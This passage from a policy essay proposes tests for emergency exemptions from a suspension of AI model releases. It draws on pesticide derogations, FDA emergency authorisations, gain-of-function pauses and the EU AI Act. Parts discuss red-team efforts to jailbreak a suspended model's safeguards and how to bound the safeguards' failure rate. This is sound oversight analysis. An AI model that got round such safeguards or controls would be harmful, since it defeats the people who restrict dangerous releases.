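Carisio and colleagues also found that 12% of authorisations exceeded the 120-day limit. The longest, for a fungicide in Spain, ran for forty months. About 7% of authorisations targeted a fruit fly, *Drosophila suzukii*, that has been established in Europe since 2008, and others targeted beet pests known there since the early twentieth century. In 2021, 62% of authorisations extended an authorised product to a new use, and 21% allowed a substance the EU had not approved. A grower of a minor crop may depend on exemptions every year because no manufacturer finds it worthwhile to seek full approval for such a small market. Treating this gap in the ordinary system as an emergency gives nobody a reason to close it.

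In 2018 the Commission banned the outdoor use of seeds coated with clothianidin or thiamethoxam, two neonicotinoid insecticides, after EFSA found that they posed high risks to bees. Belgium then authorised both under Article 53 for sugar beet and several vegetables. Two environmental groups and a beekeeper sued, arguing among other things that farmers sow coated seeds before anyone knows whether pests will appear.

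In *Pesticide Action Network Europe ASBL and Others v État belge* (2023), case C-162/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against such authorisations. The court interpreted Article 53 strictly because it is an exception. It lets governments depart from the general rule against selling unauthorised pesticides, but it does not mention the separate power under which the Commission had banned these seeds. The court added that the regulation puts health and the environment ahead of crop production. A government can therefore still use Article 53 for a substance that lacks approval, but not for a seed treatment that the EU has expressly prohibited.

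The Belgian court had also asked whether "special circumstances" include dangers that are merely plausible, or ones that are "foreseeable, common and even cyclical". The judges did not need to answer, so Europe's highest court has still not decided whether a pest that comes every year can be an emergency. Kokott (2022), the court's adviser, went further in *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott*, reading Article 53 as requiring a government to weigh a product's risks against its benefits. According to Agence Europe, she wanted the benefits to outweigh the risks significantly.

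The ruling halted a French exemption of up to three years, which the government had granted after disease ruined much of the 2020 beet crop, Reuters reported. Sugar makers, beet growers and farm cooperatives called the judges' reading very restrictive, according to Agence Europe's *Pesticides, EU farm organisations critical of restrictive interpretation of rules*. The European Commission's *Informal Technical Meeting on emergency authorisations* (2023) records that several governments warned of severe consequences for beet, maize and sunflowers, and that one cited the threat to food supplies from Russia's war in Ukraine. The French case shows that a familiar danger can still do exceptional damage in a particular year.

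Critics see the ruling as overdue. The legal scholar Mattioli calls Article 53 "a routine unlawful procedure". In *Banned pesticides still in use in the EU*, PAN Europe, one of the groups that brought the case, counts 236 derogations for 14 unapproved substances between 2019 and 2022, nearly half of them for neonicotinoids. It also reports that the Commission has begun infringement proceedings against Romania, which had granted 12 neonicotinoid derogations over more than a decade.

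The ruling cannot explain most of the fall in authorisations in 2023. In Carisio and colleagues' data, clothianidin and thiamethoxam together accounted for at most 28 authorisations a year, and the total fell by 231. Late reporting by governments may account for some of the rest. EFSA has been writing protocols for judging requests, starting with insecticides. Under these protocols, as Streissl describes them, more hazardous substances get a stricter and longer evaluation. The protocols also apply more scrutiny to common pests than to quarantine pests, which governments are trying to keep out or eradicate, so the European system has begun to treat novelty as a matter of degree.

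A legislator could copy the distinction in C-162/21. Most models under a suspension would be waiting for tests, like a pesticide without approval. A few would be suspended because testers had already found a specific danger, and the legislator could decide that no emergency justifies releasing those. The analogy is imperfect because dust from a treated seed harms bees whoever sows it, whereas much of the danger from an AI model depends on who uses it. An absolute bar therefore makes more sense for published weights, which anyone can copy, than for hosted access by a few vetted users.

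### Necessity between states

Governments themselves sometimes plead an emergency. Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001) sets out when a state can break an obligation to another state out of necessity. The Commission is a United Nations body of legal experts. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts regularly apply them. Breaking the obligation must be the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril", and must not seriously damage an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed or of the international community. The plea fails if the obligation excludes it, much as C-162/21 excludes banned seed treatments from Article 53, or if the state contributed to the situation.

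The International Court of Justice applied an earlier draft of this rule in the Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros case (1997). Hungary had agreed by treaty to build a system of Danube dams with Czechoslovakia, but it abandoned its part and pleaded the danger to the environment. The judges accepted that the environment could be an essential interest, but they found the dangers too uncertain in 1989 to be imminent. They said a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. They also held that Hungary had helped bring about the situation, since it had asked to slow the work down, then to speed it up, before abandoning it.

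It can be hard to decide whether a state has contributed to a crisis. When Argentina's economy collapsed in 2001, its emergency measures cut the income of foreign gas investors, who sued under the same treaty with the United States. The tribunal in *CMS v. Argentina* (2005) rejected the plea of necessity, partly because government policy had contributed substantially to the crisis. The tribunal in *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006) accepted the plea for about 17 months of the crisis and found no adequate proof that Argentina was to blame. Someone deciding on an AI exemption might have a day to settle the kind of question on which these tribunals disagreed after years of studying the evidence.

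### Four questions for a suspension

These rules suggest four questions about a request for a suspended model: whether the harm is serious, whether it will come before the suspension ends, whether it is new rather than recurring, and whether the applicant helped cause it. The pesticide rules and Article 25 also require that there be no adequate alternative, which is mostly a matter of proof.

Whether a harm is serious depends on whose losses count, and Article 25 is a better model for this than FIFRA. Article 25 requires weighing the interest of the state pleading necessity against the interests that the obligation protects. For AI, that means comparing the harm to people's lives, health or essential services with the danger that the suspension is meant to contain. Financial harm would still count if, say, a payment system failed and millions of people could not buy food. FIFRA's percentages,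 by contrast, measure harm against the growers' own income. Under the same rule for AI, a developer's lost sales would be an emergency if they reached a fifth of revenue, although a suspension reduces sales for nearly every developer it covers, and whoever imposed it accepted that in advance.

The date of the harm matters less than the last date on which the model could help prevent it. Deaths in an epidemic might peak five months from now, well after a 90-day suspension has ended, but the case could still be urgent if researchers must choose a vaccine design next week. A harm expected tomorrow does not justify an exemption if the model would take a month to be useful. The standard of certainty in the Danube case would be too high for a suspension of a few months, because an applicant could spend most of that time proving that the harm was inevitable. The American standard, a loss that is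 "reasonably expected", suits a short suspension better.

Novelty has proved the hardest condition to enforce, and it works differently when the ban is temporary. A pest can return to the same field for ten years, but few emergencies will return in the same form within 90 days, although the same type of problem may recur. Programmers find software flaws every day. If "recurring" refers to the type of problem, no flaw could qualify, and if it refers to the individual incident, every flaw counts as new. A workable test is whether the case goes beyond what the people who set the suspension knew would happen during it. They knew that defenders would have to fix ordinary flaws without the newest model. If that does too much harm, the remedy is an exclusion or standing access for vetted defenders, so that nobody has to describe routine work as an emergency.

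Asking whether an applicant contributed to the emergency helps prevent it from profiting from a crisis it created, or neglecting its defences because it expects to be rescued. But refusing an exemption often punishes other people, such as patients who have no control over whether their hospital updates its software. The Commission's commentary on Article 25 softens the rule by requiring a contribution that is "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral". An AI suspension could go further and let fault bar an applicant only when the applicant would be the main beneficiary of the exemption. If refusal would harm others, the decision-maker could grant the exemption and deal with the fault afterwards.

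### An outbreak, a software flaw and a lost customer

An outbreak of an unfamiliar and deadly disease easily meets most of these conditions. The harm is serious and new, and a public health agency has rarely caused it. Timing is the hardest condition to meet, because the agency has to name a decision that the model would improve before the suspension ends. Seasonal influenza is a harder case. It may kill many more people in a year than a new virus that has infected fifty, but health agencies expect it every winter and can plan for it, so it resembles the plant bug on cotton. A decision-maker could justify granting an exemption for the fifty cases and refusing one for an ordinary influenza season, though the priorities may seem backwards. The fifty cases could multiply in ways nobody has planned for, while the suspension itself could have provided for access to models for seasonal influenza.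 An unusually severe strain would be a reason to treat that season as new, as with the beet disease of 2020.

A newly found software flaw usually meets the timing requirement, since attackers may exploit it within days. Its seriousness varies widely. A flaw in a little-used program is routine, but one in software that runs hospitals or power grids, and that attackers are already using, is far more serious than the flaws programmers routinely repair. Whether the applicant contributed to the emergency is harder to judge when the applicant is an AI developer. Suppose a company uses its unreleased model to find hundreds of serious flaws in other people's software, then argues that it must release the model so that everyone can repair them. The company did not create the flaws, and publishing them without a remedy would be dangerous. But it chose when to look and when to announce the results,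 so it could produce an emergency whenever it wanted one. It could also report the flaws privately to the programmers responsible, or use the model to help write the repairs, without releasing the model.

A developer losing customers to a rival might pass two of the four tests. Its losses could exceed FIFRA's threshold of 20% of gross revenue, and customers who switch suppliers during the suspension may not come back. But it would fail the novelty test, because competition is a normal part of business, and it may also fail the contribution test, because it planned around a release date that it knew a suspension could delay. Weighing the four results against one another could still lead to an exemption, which is a good reason to require applicants to pass every test.

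The developer may still have a legitimate grievance. If a suspension covers one company and not its rivals, as the June 2026 directive did, the company can fairly ask the government to widen or lift it. The same goes for a developer that describes its own losses as a national emergency because a foreign rival is catching up.

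## What an applicant must prove

An applicant can face a real emergency and still be wrong about the remedy. The suspended model might not help, another model might do as well, or the release might cause more harm than it prevents. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes the same judgement about medicines when it decides whether to allow an unapproved product in a crisis. It grants these Emergency Use Authorizations under Section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

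### From declaration to authorisation

FDA cannot use this power until the Secretary of Health and Human Services declares that circumstances justify it. The U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* gives four grounds for that declaration. Three are official findings of an emergency, or a significant potential for one: a domestic emergency involving a heightened risk of attack with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agents, a similar military emergency, or a public health emergency that affects national security or the health and security of Americans abroad. The fourth is the identification of a "material threat" serious enough to affect national security or the health and security of Americans abroad.

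A declaration makes a type of product, such as diagnostic tests, eligible for authorisation, but does not itself authorise any product. One declaration can support many authorisations. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* still lists three tests for H7N9 bird flu under a declaration from April 2013. This kind of declaration is separate from the better-known declaration of a public health emergency, so an authorisation can outlast that emergency.

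A manufacturer or government department then asks FDA to authorise a particular product. FDA must conclude that the threat can cause a serious or life-threatening disease. It must also reasonably believe that the product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. There must be no adequate, approved and available alternative. FDA can still refuse a product that meets all these conditions.

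The "may be effective" standard requires less evidence than ordinary approval, according to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017). For ordinary approval, a manufacturer needs "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies (Parasidis, Berman and Zettler, 2021). In an emergency, FDA looks at the totality of the evidence and considers controlled trials only "if available", so laboratory and animal results can be enough.

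FDA must periodically review each authorisation. It can revoke one if the emergency has ended, the product no longer meets the criteria, or other circumstances make revocation appropriate to protect the public. It must publish its reasons for granting and for revoking, so readers can compare what it knew at each point.

### Two drugs under one standard

Hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine are malaria drugs, and doctors also prescribe hydroxychloroquine for lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. On March 28, 2020 the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a federal agency that develops medicines for emergencies, asked FDA to authorise both for Covid-19. FDA agreed the same day, noting in its authorisation letter that several countries already recommended the drugs on the basis of "limited in-vitro and anecdotal clinical data" (FDA, 2020).

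FDA later listed the evidence it had relied on. In laboratory studies, the drugs had acted against the virus. A brief report on 100 patients in China described better results than in an unspecified comparison group, and a French survey of 20 patients found that the amount of virus fell over six days. FDA cited no randomised trial. It had better evidence on safety, because doctors had prescribed the drugs for years at similar doses. There was also no approved alternative for treating Covid-19. FDA allowed the drugs only for hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial.

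An internal FDA review, which BuzzFeed News obtained through a lawsuit, described the evidence for authorizing malaria drugs for COVID-19 as "minimal data". According to BioCentury's *Documents show minimal data supported FDA's authorization of malaria drugs for COVID-19* (2020), the review did not explain how FDA had weighed the potential benefits.

FDA revoked the authorisation on June 15, after 79 days. By then the RECOVERY trial had randomly assigned 1,542 hospital patients to hydroxychloroquine and 3,132 to usual care. FDA (2020) reported that 25.7% of the hydroxychloroquine group and 23.5% of the usual-care group died. The difference could have been due to chance, but the investigators concluded that the data ruled out any meaningful survival benefit. A randomised trial of 150 patients had also found that the drug did not clear the virus any faster.

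FDA could have found one of the mistakes without a trial. The early papers compared the concentration of the drug in the lungs with the concentration that stopped the virus in a dish. FDA's pharmacologists later pointed out that only the free drug should be compared. At the authorised doses, the free concentration stays well below the effective level, and a dose high enough to reach that level would be too toxic. The pharmacologists worked this out partly by rereading the papers that FDA had used in March, so a few more days of review might have caught the mistake.

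Monitoring after the decision was also poor. By late May the national stockpile had sent out about 2.4 million courses of hydroxychloroquine, but BARDA had reports on the outcomes of only 1,763 patients. Nobody knew how many courses patients had taken. FDA could learn almost nothing from so few reports with no comparison group.

Baricitinib, an arthritis drug, is a more encouraging case. Its manufacturer applied on October 15, 2020, and on November 19 FDA authorised it, together with the antiviral remdesivir, for patients in hospital with severe Covid-19. According to *Accelerated therapeutic development during COVID-19* (Katayama and Shikano, 2025), the application rested on one large placebo-controlled trial, ACTT-2. The typical patient on baricitinib recovered in seven days, compared with eight on placebo. Fewer patients died on baricitinib, but the difference could have been due to chance.

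Stronger evidence came later from the COV-BARRIER trial, in which 8% of patients on baricitinib died within 28 days, against 13% on placebo. But the trial did not show a clear effect on disease progression, its main measure. FDA relied on this trial when it stopped requiring doctors to give remdesivir with baricitinib. In May 2022 the agency fully approved baricitinib for adults in hospital who needed oxygen or ventilation.

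FDA found it "reasonable to believe" that each drug "may be effective", although it had a randomised trial for one and only a few non-randomised reports for the other. The wording is therefore a poor guide to how strong the evidence is. Two cases are too few to show how often the standard fails. Katayama and Shikano studied 14 authorised treatments and found placebo-controlled evidence for 13 of them, but their sample did not include hydroxychloroquine. FDA's reviews of the 14 took between 15 and 271 days. The quickest was for remdesivir, which already had large trials under way, so a fast decision can rest on strong evidence if somebody starts collecting it early.

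Some researchers worry that authorising a treatment early discourages patients from joining the trials that would test it. Paneth, Casadevall and Joyner (2023) reply in *The emergency use authorization for COVID‐19 convalescent plasma reduced mortality* that, for eight treatments, researchers ran more than four times as many randomised trials after authorisation as before. This is weak evidence that authorisation encouraged trials, because research on Covid-19 was growing anyway, but it suggests that an early decision need not stop the search for better evidence.

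### Covid authorisations in 2025 and 2026

On August 27, 2025, FDA revoked its emergency authorisations for the Pfizer-BioNTech, Moderna and Novavax vaccines. FDA's *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products* (2025) explains that approved vaccines now existed for people aged 65 and over and for younger people at high risk, and that widespread immunity had reduced severe illness. FDA used its broad power to revoke in "other circumstances", and did not act on safety concerns or on a finding that the vaccines failed the original criteria. Healthy people under 65 lost access to vaccines under these authorisations, although the approvals FDA cited did not cover them.

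Emergency authorisations for Covid treatments lasted longer. On June 29, 2026 the Secretary found that the circumstances justifying emergency use of Covid drugs no longer existed, but the declaration does not end until June 29, 2027. Until then, baricitinib remains available for children and molnupiravir for some adults, according to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorizations for Drugs and Non-Vaccine Biological Products*. FDA authorised molnupiravir, an antiviral, in December 2021 and has never approved it. The declarations for tests, masks and other devices end on December 26, 2026, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *Public Inspection* (2026). A product can therefore stay in use for years on evidence that FDA accepted because there was no time to get more.

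### A rule for suspended models

FDA compares benefits and risks without a formula, but a decision-maker can write the comparison for an AI model in one line. Let *H* be the harm that a release could avert before the suspension ends, *p* the chance that it does so, and *R* the expected harm that the release adds. The decision-maker should grant an exemption only if

*p* × *H* > *R*.

*H* includes later harm if only a step taken during the suspension can prevent it.

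Suppose contaminated food will make another 1,000 people ill before the suspension ends, and a health agency wants to use the model to trace the source through delivery records. If the chance of success is 0.3, the release would avert 300 illnesses on average, so *R* must be below 300. If a model already on sale would avert 250 of those, the release would avert only 50 more, so *R* must be below 50.

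Breaking *p* into steps shows how much of it depends on the model. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of finding the source, officials then have a 75% chance of confirming it in time, and the recall then has a 50% chance of working. Multiplying these gives a *p* of 0.3. A perfect model would raise *p* only to 0.375, because the agency would still have to confirm the source and recall the food. An applicant who can prove only that the model is very capable has therefore proved one of the three steps.

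*R* is much harder to estimate because it may be a tiny chance of a very large harm. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that someone will use the model to make 200,000 people ill, *R* is 200, and the agency gets the model if it has no alternative. If the chance is 1 in 500, *R* is 400, and the agency does not get it. No test could tell those two probabilities apart within a few days. Reducing *R*, for instance by giving access only to the agency's own staff, is easier than measuring it precisely.

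The rule also has to count people whom FDA's comparison mostly leaves out. The patient who takes an emergency drug gets most of the benefit and bears most of the risk, and Section 564 requires FDA, as far as practicable, to ensure patients know they can refuse an unapproved product. Someone whose bank or hospital is attacked with a released model has no such choice. *R* must therefore include harm to everyone, in the same units as *H*. If a release would prevent illnesses but might cause financial losses, the decision-maker has to judge how much of one is worth how much of the other, and should make that judgment public.

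Requiring a clear margin between the two sides would also help screen out mistaken estimates. Applicants are likely to apply when their estimate of *p* is high, and some of those estimates will be high by mistake. The cases that only just pass will include many of these mistakes. Similarly, the first hopeful reports about hydroxychloroquine attracted attention before anyone had tried to repeat them.

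### When another model would do

Section 564 treats the lack of an alternative as a yes-or-no condition, but FDA's 2017 guidance makes it more flexible. An approved alternative can count as "unavailable" if there is not enough of it, and as "inadequate" if some patients cannot take it or the disease is resistant to it. FDA can then limit the new product to people the alternative does not help. For example, it limits molnupiravir to high-risk adults who cannot get other Covid treatments or for whom those treatments are unsuitable.

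The same questions apply to AI. A released model is inadequate if it cannot do the task, and unavailable if the applicant cannot get enough capacity in time. The case is harder when a released model could do the task but its safeguards block the request, as they might when a defender asks how an attack works. The remedy then is to ask the developer to relax them for one vetted user, which adds less risk than releasing a more capable model.

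A lack of alternatives doesn't raise *p*. It only means that there is nothing to subtract from the expected benefit in the formula. In March 2020, doctors had no approved treatment for Covid-19, which made hydroxychloroquine easier to authorise but no more likely to work.

Anthropic's objection to the June 2026 directive shows why both the risk and the benefit of an exemption should be measured against what other models already provide. If Anthropic was right that other public models had the same capability, attackers gained little from Fable 5, and *R* was small. But defenders also lost little when it was withdrawn, so the expected benefit of an exemption was small too. A developer cannot fairly argue to the government that its model adds nothing new and then claim to the decision-maker that it has no substitute.

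In the food example, suppose misuse of the model would cause 220 illnesses, but misusers could cause 180 of them with models already on sale. The release therefore adds 40 illnesses, which is *R*. The benefit beyond what the available model provides is 50, so the agency narrowly qualifies. If the decision-maker subtracted the alternative only from the benefit, it would compare 50 with 220 and refuse. If it subtracted the alternative only from the risk, it would compare 300 with 40 and conclude that the agency easily qualifies.

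An applicant can still argue consistently that the benefit is large and the risk small if the two claims concern different tasks or different users. Anthropic's comparison covered the flaws in one report, so it doesn't show whether other models could trace an outbreak equally well. An outbreak team could argue that the suspended model is much better at tracing the outbreak, and that the risk is low because only ten named scientists would use it. Because the low risk comes from limited access, it doesn't imply that other models are just as capable.

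### What anyone can test within days

Evaluators can compare AI models much faster than doctors can compare drugs. They can give the suspended model and the best available ones the same past cases, such as solved outbreaks or repaired software flaws, and see within a day or two which does better. The cases must be more recent than the models' training data, or a model may already have learned the answers. A suspension that used California's definition of deployment would allow such tests without an exemption.

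Evaluators could also run the suspended model on an applicant's problem and give them the results. An exemption would then matter mostly for applicants who must work with the model continuously, such as those defending a live network, or who cannot share their data.

A good test score has the same weakness as hydroxychloroquine's results in a dish, because both come from artificial conditions. The applicant needs other evidence for the remaining steps: network logs that show intruders, laboratory confirmation of cases, and the names of the people who would use the model and act on its findings. The FDA's guidance similarly asks applicants to explain where, when and how they expect people to use the product. Most organisations in a real emergency should already have this information or be able to collect it within hours.

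Evidence about *R* takes longer to produce, so developers need to start before the emergency. The FDA encourages manufacturers to submit data on promising products early, and it can authorise a product before an attack or outbreak happens, because some exposures need treatment within hours. Developers could likewise file their safety tests for each suspended model when the suspension begins. An urgent applicant would then have to prove only the emergency and the benefit.

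Anthropic had evidence of this kind in June. It said the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But Anthropic also expected that someone would probably find one eventually, so the failure to find one becomes less reassuring over time.

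Even if testers never break a safeguard, they can't show that its failure rate is zero. If 3,000 independent attempts all fail, testers can be about 95% confident that the success rate is below 1 in 1,000. Real attackers learn from each failure and share what works, so their attempts aren't independent, and the figure is too optimistic for a model that anyone can use. It may be reasonable for a small group of vetted users with no wish to break the safeguards.

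Evidence can also come after a decision. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. A developer that hosts a model can record how people use it without relying on busy staff to fill in forms, as the failed monitoring of hydroxychloroquine did. These records would show attempts at misuse but not whether the model had prevented any illnesses, so the recipient would still have to report that.

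### Who should bear the burden of proof

Under Section 564, the product stays off the market unless FDA reaches every required conclusion. An AI suspension should likewise keep models unreleased by default, because whoever imposed it has already decided that releases in general are too risky for now. The applicant should have to justify an exception.

A hospital can show that intruders are in its network, but it can't measure how easily someone could misuse a model it has never been allowed to see. Requiring it to prove *R* would therefore amount to refusing the exemption. The hospital should have to prove the emergency, explain how it would use the model, and show that it tried the available models or had no time to try them. The developer should have to supply its safety tests and explain how it would control access.

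The authority must also show what risk the suspension is meant to prevent. According to Anthropic, the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a single narrow jailbreak when it ordered the June suspension. Without a description of the risk, a developer cannot respond to it and a decision-maker cannot estimate *R*. If the reasons are secret, the authority could give them to the decision-maker privately. If it gives no reasons, the decision-maker should not assume that *R* is large.

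If the evidence on *R* is still missing when the decision is due, the decision-maker should refuse any request to publish weights, however urgent the need. Strong evidence of the emergency and the benefit could be enough to allow a few named users hosted access, which the developer can cut off.

This burden favours large organisations, which can write better applications than a small hospital can. A public agency could apply on a small hospital's behalf, and FDA expects many of the requests it receives to come from government departments. But a government applicant should have to prove as much as anyone else. BARDA and FDA both belong to the Department of Health and Human Services, and FDA approved BARDA's hydroxychloroquine request within a day. Rick Bright, the BARDA director to whom FDA addressed its approval, later alleged political pressure.

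## Who decides, and how fast

A slower decision on hydroxychloroquine, made by someone more independent of the applicant, might have been better, but a late exemption can be as useless as a refusal. US officials faced this problem between 2014 and 2017, when they suspended funding for some research on dangerous viruses. The suspension included an emergency exception from the start.

### The 2014 pause on virus research

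Gain-of-function research alters a virus or other microbe so that it does something new, such as infecting a different animal or spreading more easily. Virologists use it to learn which natural strains could become dangerous and to create laboratory animals for testing vaccines. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic. On October 17, 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the US government stopped funding some of this work while it assessed the risks and benefits.

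The National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, issued *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* in 2014. The pause covered projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible through the air, but not ordinary testing of naturally occurring viruses. The head of a funding agency could make an exception for research that was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". The notice set no deadline for this decision and did not define urgency.

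MERS, a severe lung disease, was then spreading in the Middle East, and the pause stopped attempts to adapt the virus to mice for testing treatments. Five days after the announcement, the MERS researcher Matthew Frieman told the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) that this was "potentially the worst time" for a pause, according to KCUR (2014). The flu researcher Stacey Schultz-Cherry said NIH had ordered her to stop monitoring flu viruses already in circulation, although the pause did not cover that work.

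By late November, officials had written to the affected researchers to clarify that they could continue such monitoring. NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2014) record that the programme officer responsible for the grant reviewed each project first, followed by an internal committee, the office of the director of NIH's infectious disease institute, and finally the director of NIH. For exceptions, NIH also consulted its parent department and notified the White House. Researchers had about 90 days to submit material. An official expected the pause to affect only about 18 projects, but the board still wanted a faster process for exceptions.

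Two months into the pause, NIH let seven projects resume: all five that used a mouse model of MERS, and two on flu. According to KRCU's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014), coronavirus researchers had argued at a public meeting the day before that their changes would probably make the virus worse for mice but not for people. Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of earlier flu experiments, found this convincing. The argument is good, but it concerns risk, not urgency. If it is right, the mouse studies hardly belonged in the pause, and a better definition would have spared them the two-month delay. Ron Fouchier, whose bird flu experiments had caused much of the controversy, asked the government to define the worrying experiments more clearly, instead of requesting an exception, so that he could continue with the rest.

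Some agencies never needed an exception because they decided the pause did not cover their work. An internal board at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention cleared the agency's own projects. The Department of Agriculture cleared its bird flu research, partly because the research used poultry and the pause concerned mammals. University researchers with NIH grants had to wait for several levels of officials to decide.

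The government expected its assessment to take about a year, but it took three. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) explains that in December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a framework for reviewing gain-of-function research, and NIH lifted the pause. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, the pause had stopped 21 projects, and NIH had funded 10 of them through exemptions. NIH's director, Francis Collins, described the framework as "just a way of regularizing the process", so case-by-case review, which had begun as an exception, became the rule.

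The framework required researchers to show that no safer method could answer their question equally well. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch objected that some questions can be answered only by dangerous experiments, so a researcher could pass the test by choosing such a question. Someone applying to use a suspended AI model could similarly pass by describing the task so narrowly that no other model could do it.

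### A suspension with nobody to ask

President Trump suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in May 2025, this time for any infectious agent or toxin. The order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), has one sentence on exceptions. Agency heads must report any exception to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who reviews it in consultation with the national security adviser and other agencies. The order does not state what would justify an exception or whether the director can reverse one.

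Six weeks later, NIH stopped accepting requests for exceptions for research that met the order's definition (*Implementation Update*, 2025). After that, the only way to keep a project going was to show that it did not meet the definition. Staff at the infectious disease institute listed the projects that might meet it, then removed those they judged not to. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, overruled them and ordered them to submit the full list, according to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. NIH called the staff's assessment inappropriate because a later policy would govern the final decisions.

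The Treatment Action Group, a health advocacy organisation, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis, a disease that spreads slowly and that doctors can treat. Pausing too much at first is defensible if officials start sorting it out soon. The order gave them 120 days to write the new policy, but they issued it on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. Until then, an NIH-funded researcher with an urgent project that met the definition had nobody to ask for an exemption.

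*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) permanently bans federal funding for research that meets its definition of dangerous. If research only might meet the definition, a new independent body reviews it and should make a recommendation within 90 days. The funding agency then decides. In urgent cases, an agency head can consult two senior White House officials and then request an expedited review of 30 days or less. The research's potential benefits must exceed its risks. The research must also either be critical to national security or result directly from a declared public health or agricultural emergency and be necessary for an effective response.

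This is a clear advance on 2014 because it sets a time limit and separates the scientific assessment from the funding decision. But an agency head must conclude that the benefits exceed the risks before asking the review body to examine them, and researchers cannot request an expedited review themselves. The policy does not specify whose declaration of an emergency counts, so it is unclear whether an outbreak abroad, like MERS in 2014, would qualify. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that Lipsitch, who supports tighter oversight, thinks the policy could prove either too lax or too strict in practice. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting the work.

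Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), paused projects could not restart until the review body existed and agencies had issued guidance. The policy allowed 90 days to set up the body and, in different passages, 120 or 180 days for the guidance, so the suspension could last into January 2027 even if every deadline were met. Expedited review also depended on the new body, so it was unavailable for as long as ordinary review. An AI suspension could avoid this delay by naming a temporary decision-maker on its first day.

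### Exemptions by e-mail

Section 112(i)(4) of the Clean Air Act lets the President exempt a factory or power station from limits on hazardous air pollutants, such as mercury, for up to two years at a time. EPA's *Clean Air Act Section 112 Presidential Exemption Information* gives two conditions, neither of which requires an emergency: the technology to meet the limit is not available, and the exemption is in the national security interests of the United States.

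In March 2025 EPA set up a mailbox and invited companies to request exemptions by the end of the month. Companies could seek exemptions from nine rules that EPA was reconsidering, which covered plants ranging from copper smelters to tyre factories. They had to name the facility and the limit, state how much time they wanted, and explain why both conditions applied. Because EPA might soon weaken these rules, an exempted plant could end up never having to meet the stricter limits.

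On April 8 President Trump signed a proclamation exempting dozens of coal-fired power stations from one of the rules. It justified all the exemptions on the grounds that the necessary technology did not exist in a commercially viable form and that plant closures would endanger the electricity grid and therefore national security. These published reasons did not explain why any particular plant qualified.

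The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), which opposes the exemptions, sued EPA for its records. EDF's *Trump EPA Political Appointees Scrambled to Offer Free Pass to Pollute* reports that more than 160 facilities are exempt and that nearly two million Americans live near one. According to EDF's summary of the records, EPA's air office met industry representatives on March 6, six days before the agency announced the process. The owner of the Colstrip coal plant in Montana met an EPA appointee several times and e-mailed about its request, and the plant later received an exemption.

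An urgent case may require contact between applicants and officials, and such contact is not improper in itself. But EPA's published procedure included no stage for a plant's neighbours to respond to the plant's request. Environmental groups challenged the coal-plant exemptions in court later in 2025, after the President had granted them.

### Article 46 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has a rule of this kind for AI. Its AI Act classifies some AI systems as high-risk, including certain systems used in policing, hiring and critical infrastructure. Before selling such a system or putting it into use, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 46 lets a national market surveillance authority, which enforces rules for products on sale, authorise the sale or use of a particular high-risk system before the assessment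 is complete.

The authority can grant this permission only for exceptional reasons of public security, the protection of people's life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets. The permission applies only in that country, for a limited period while the assessment continues. The Act does not give the period in days, but it requires the assessors to finish without undue delay.

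The authority must also conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality and human oversight. Article 46 therefore relaxes only the procedure, and the authority has to quickly reach the same conclusion that the full assessment is supposed to establish. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider assesses its own system, so the authority might be the first outsider to examine it.

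After granting an authorisation, the authority informs the European Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within 15 calendar days, the Act treats the authorisation as justified. If another government objects, or the Commission considers the authorisation unlawful or the finding of compliance unfounded, the Commission consults the country and the companies concerned and then decides whether the authorisation is justified. If it is not, the national authority must withdraw it. Article 46 does not require anyone to stop using the system in the meantime.

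Police and civil protection authorities can use a system without prior authorisation in a justified situation of urgency, either for exceptional reasons of public security or because of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. They must request authorisation during or after the use, without undue delay. If the request is refused, they must stop using the system immediately and discard all the results.

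There is almost no record of Article 46 being used, because no one needs an exemption until the law requires an assessment. The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. The article also covers AI systems for particular high-risk uses, not general-purpose models, so it would not by itself exempt a frontier model from a suspension. Drafters of a suspension could still easily copy its combination of a quick national decision and a short period for objections.

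### Choosing the decision-maker

| Procedure | Who decides | Who else has a role | Time limit | Public reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
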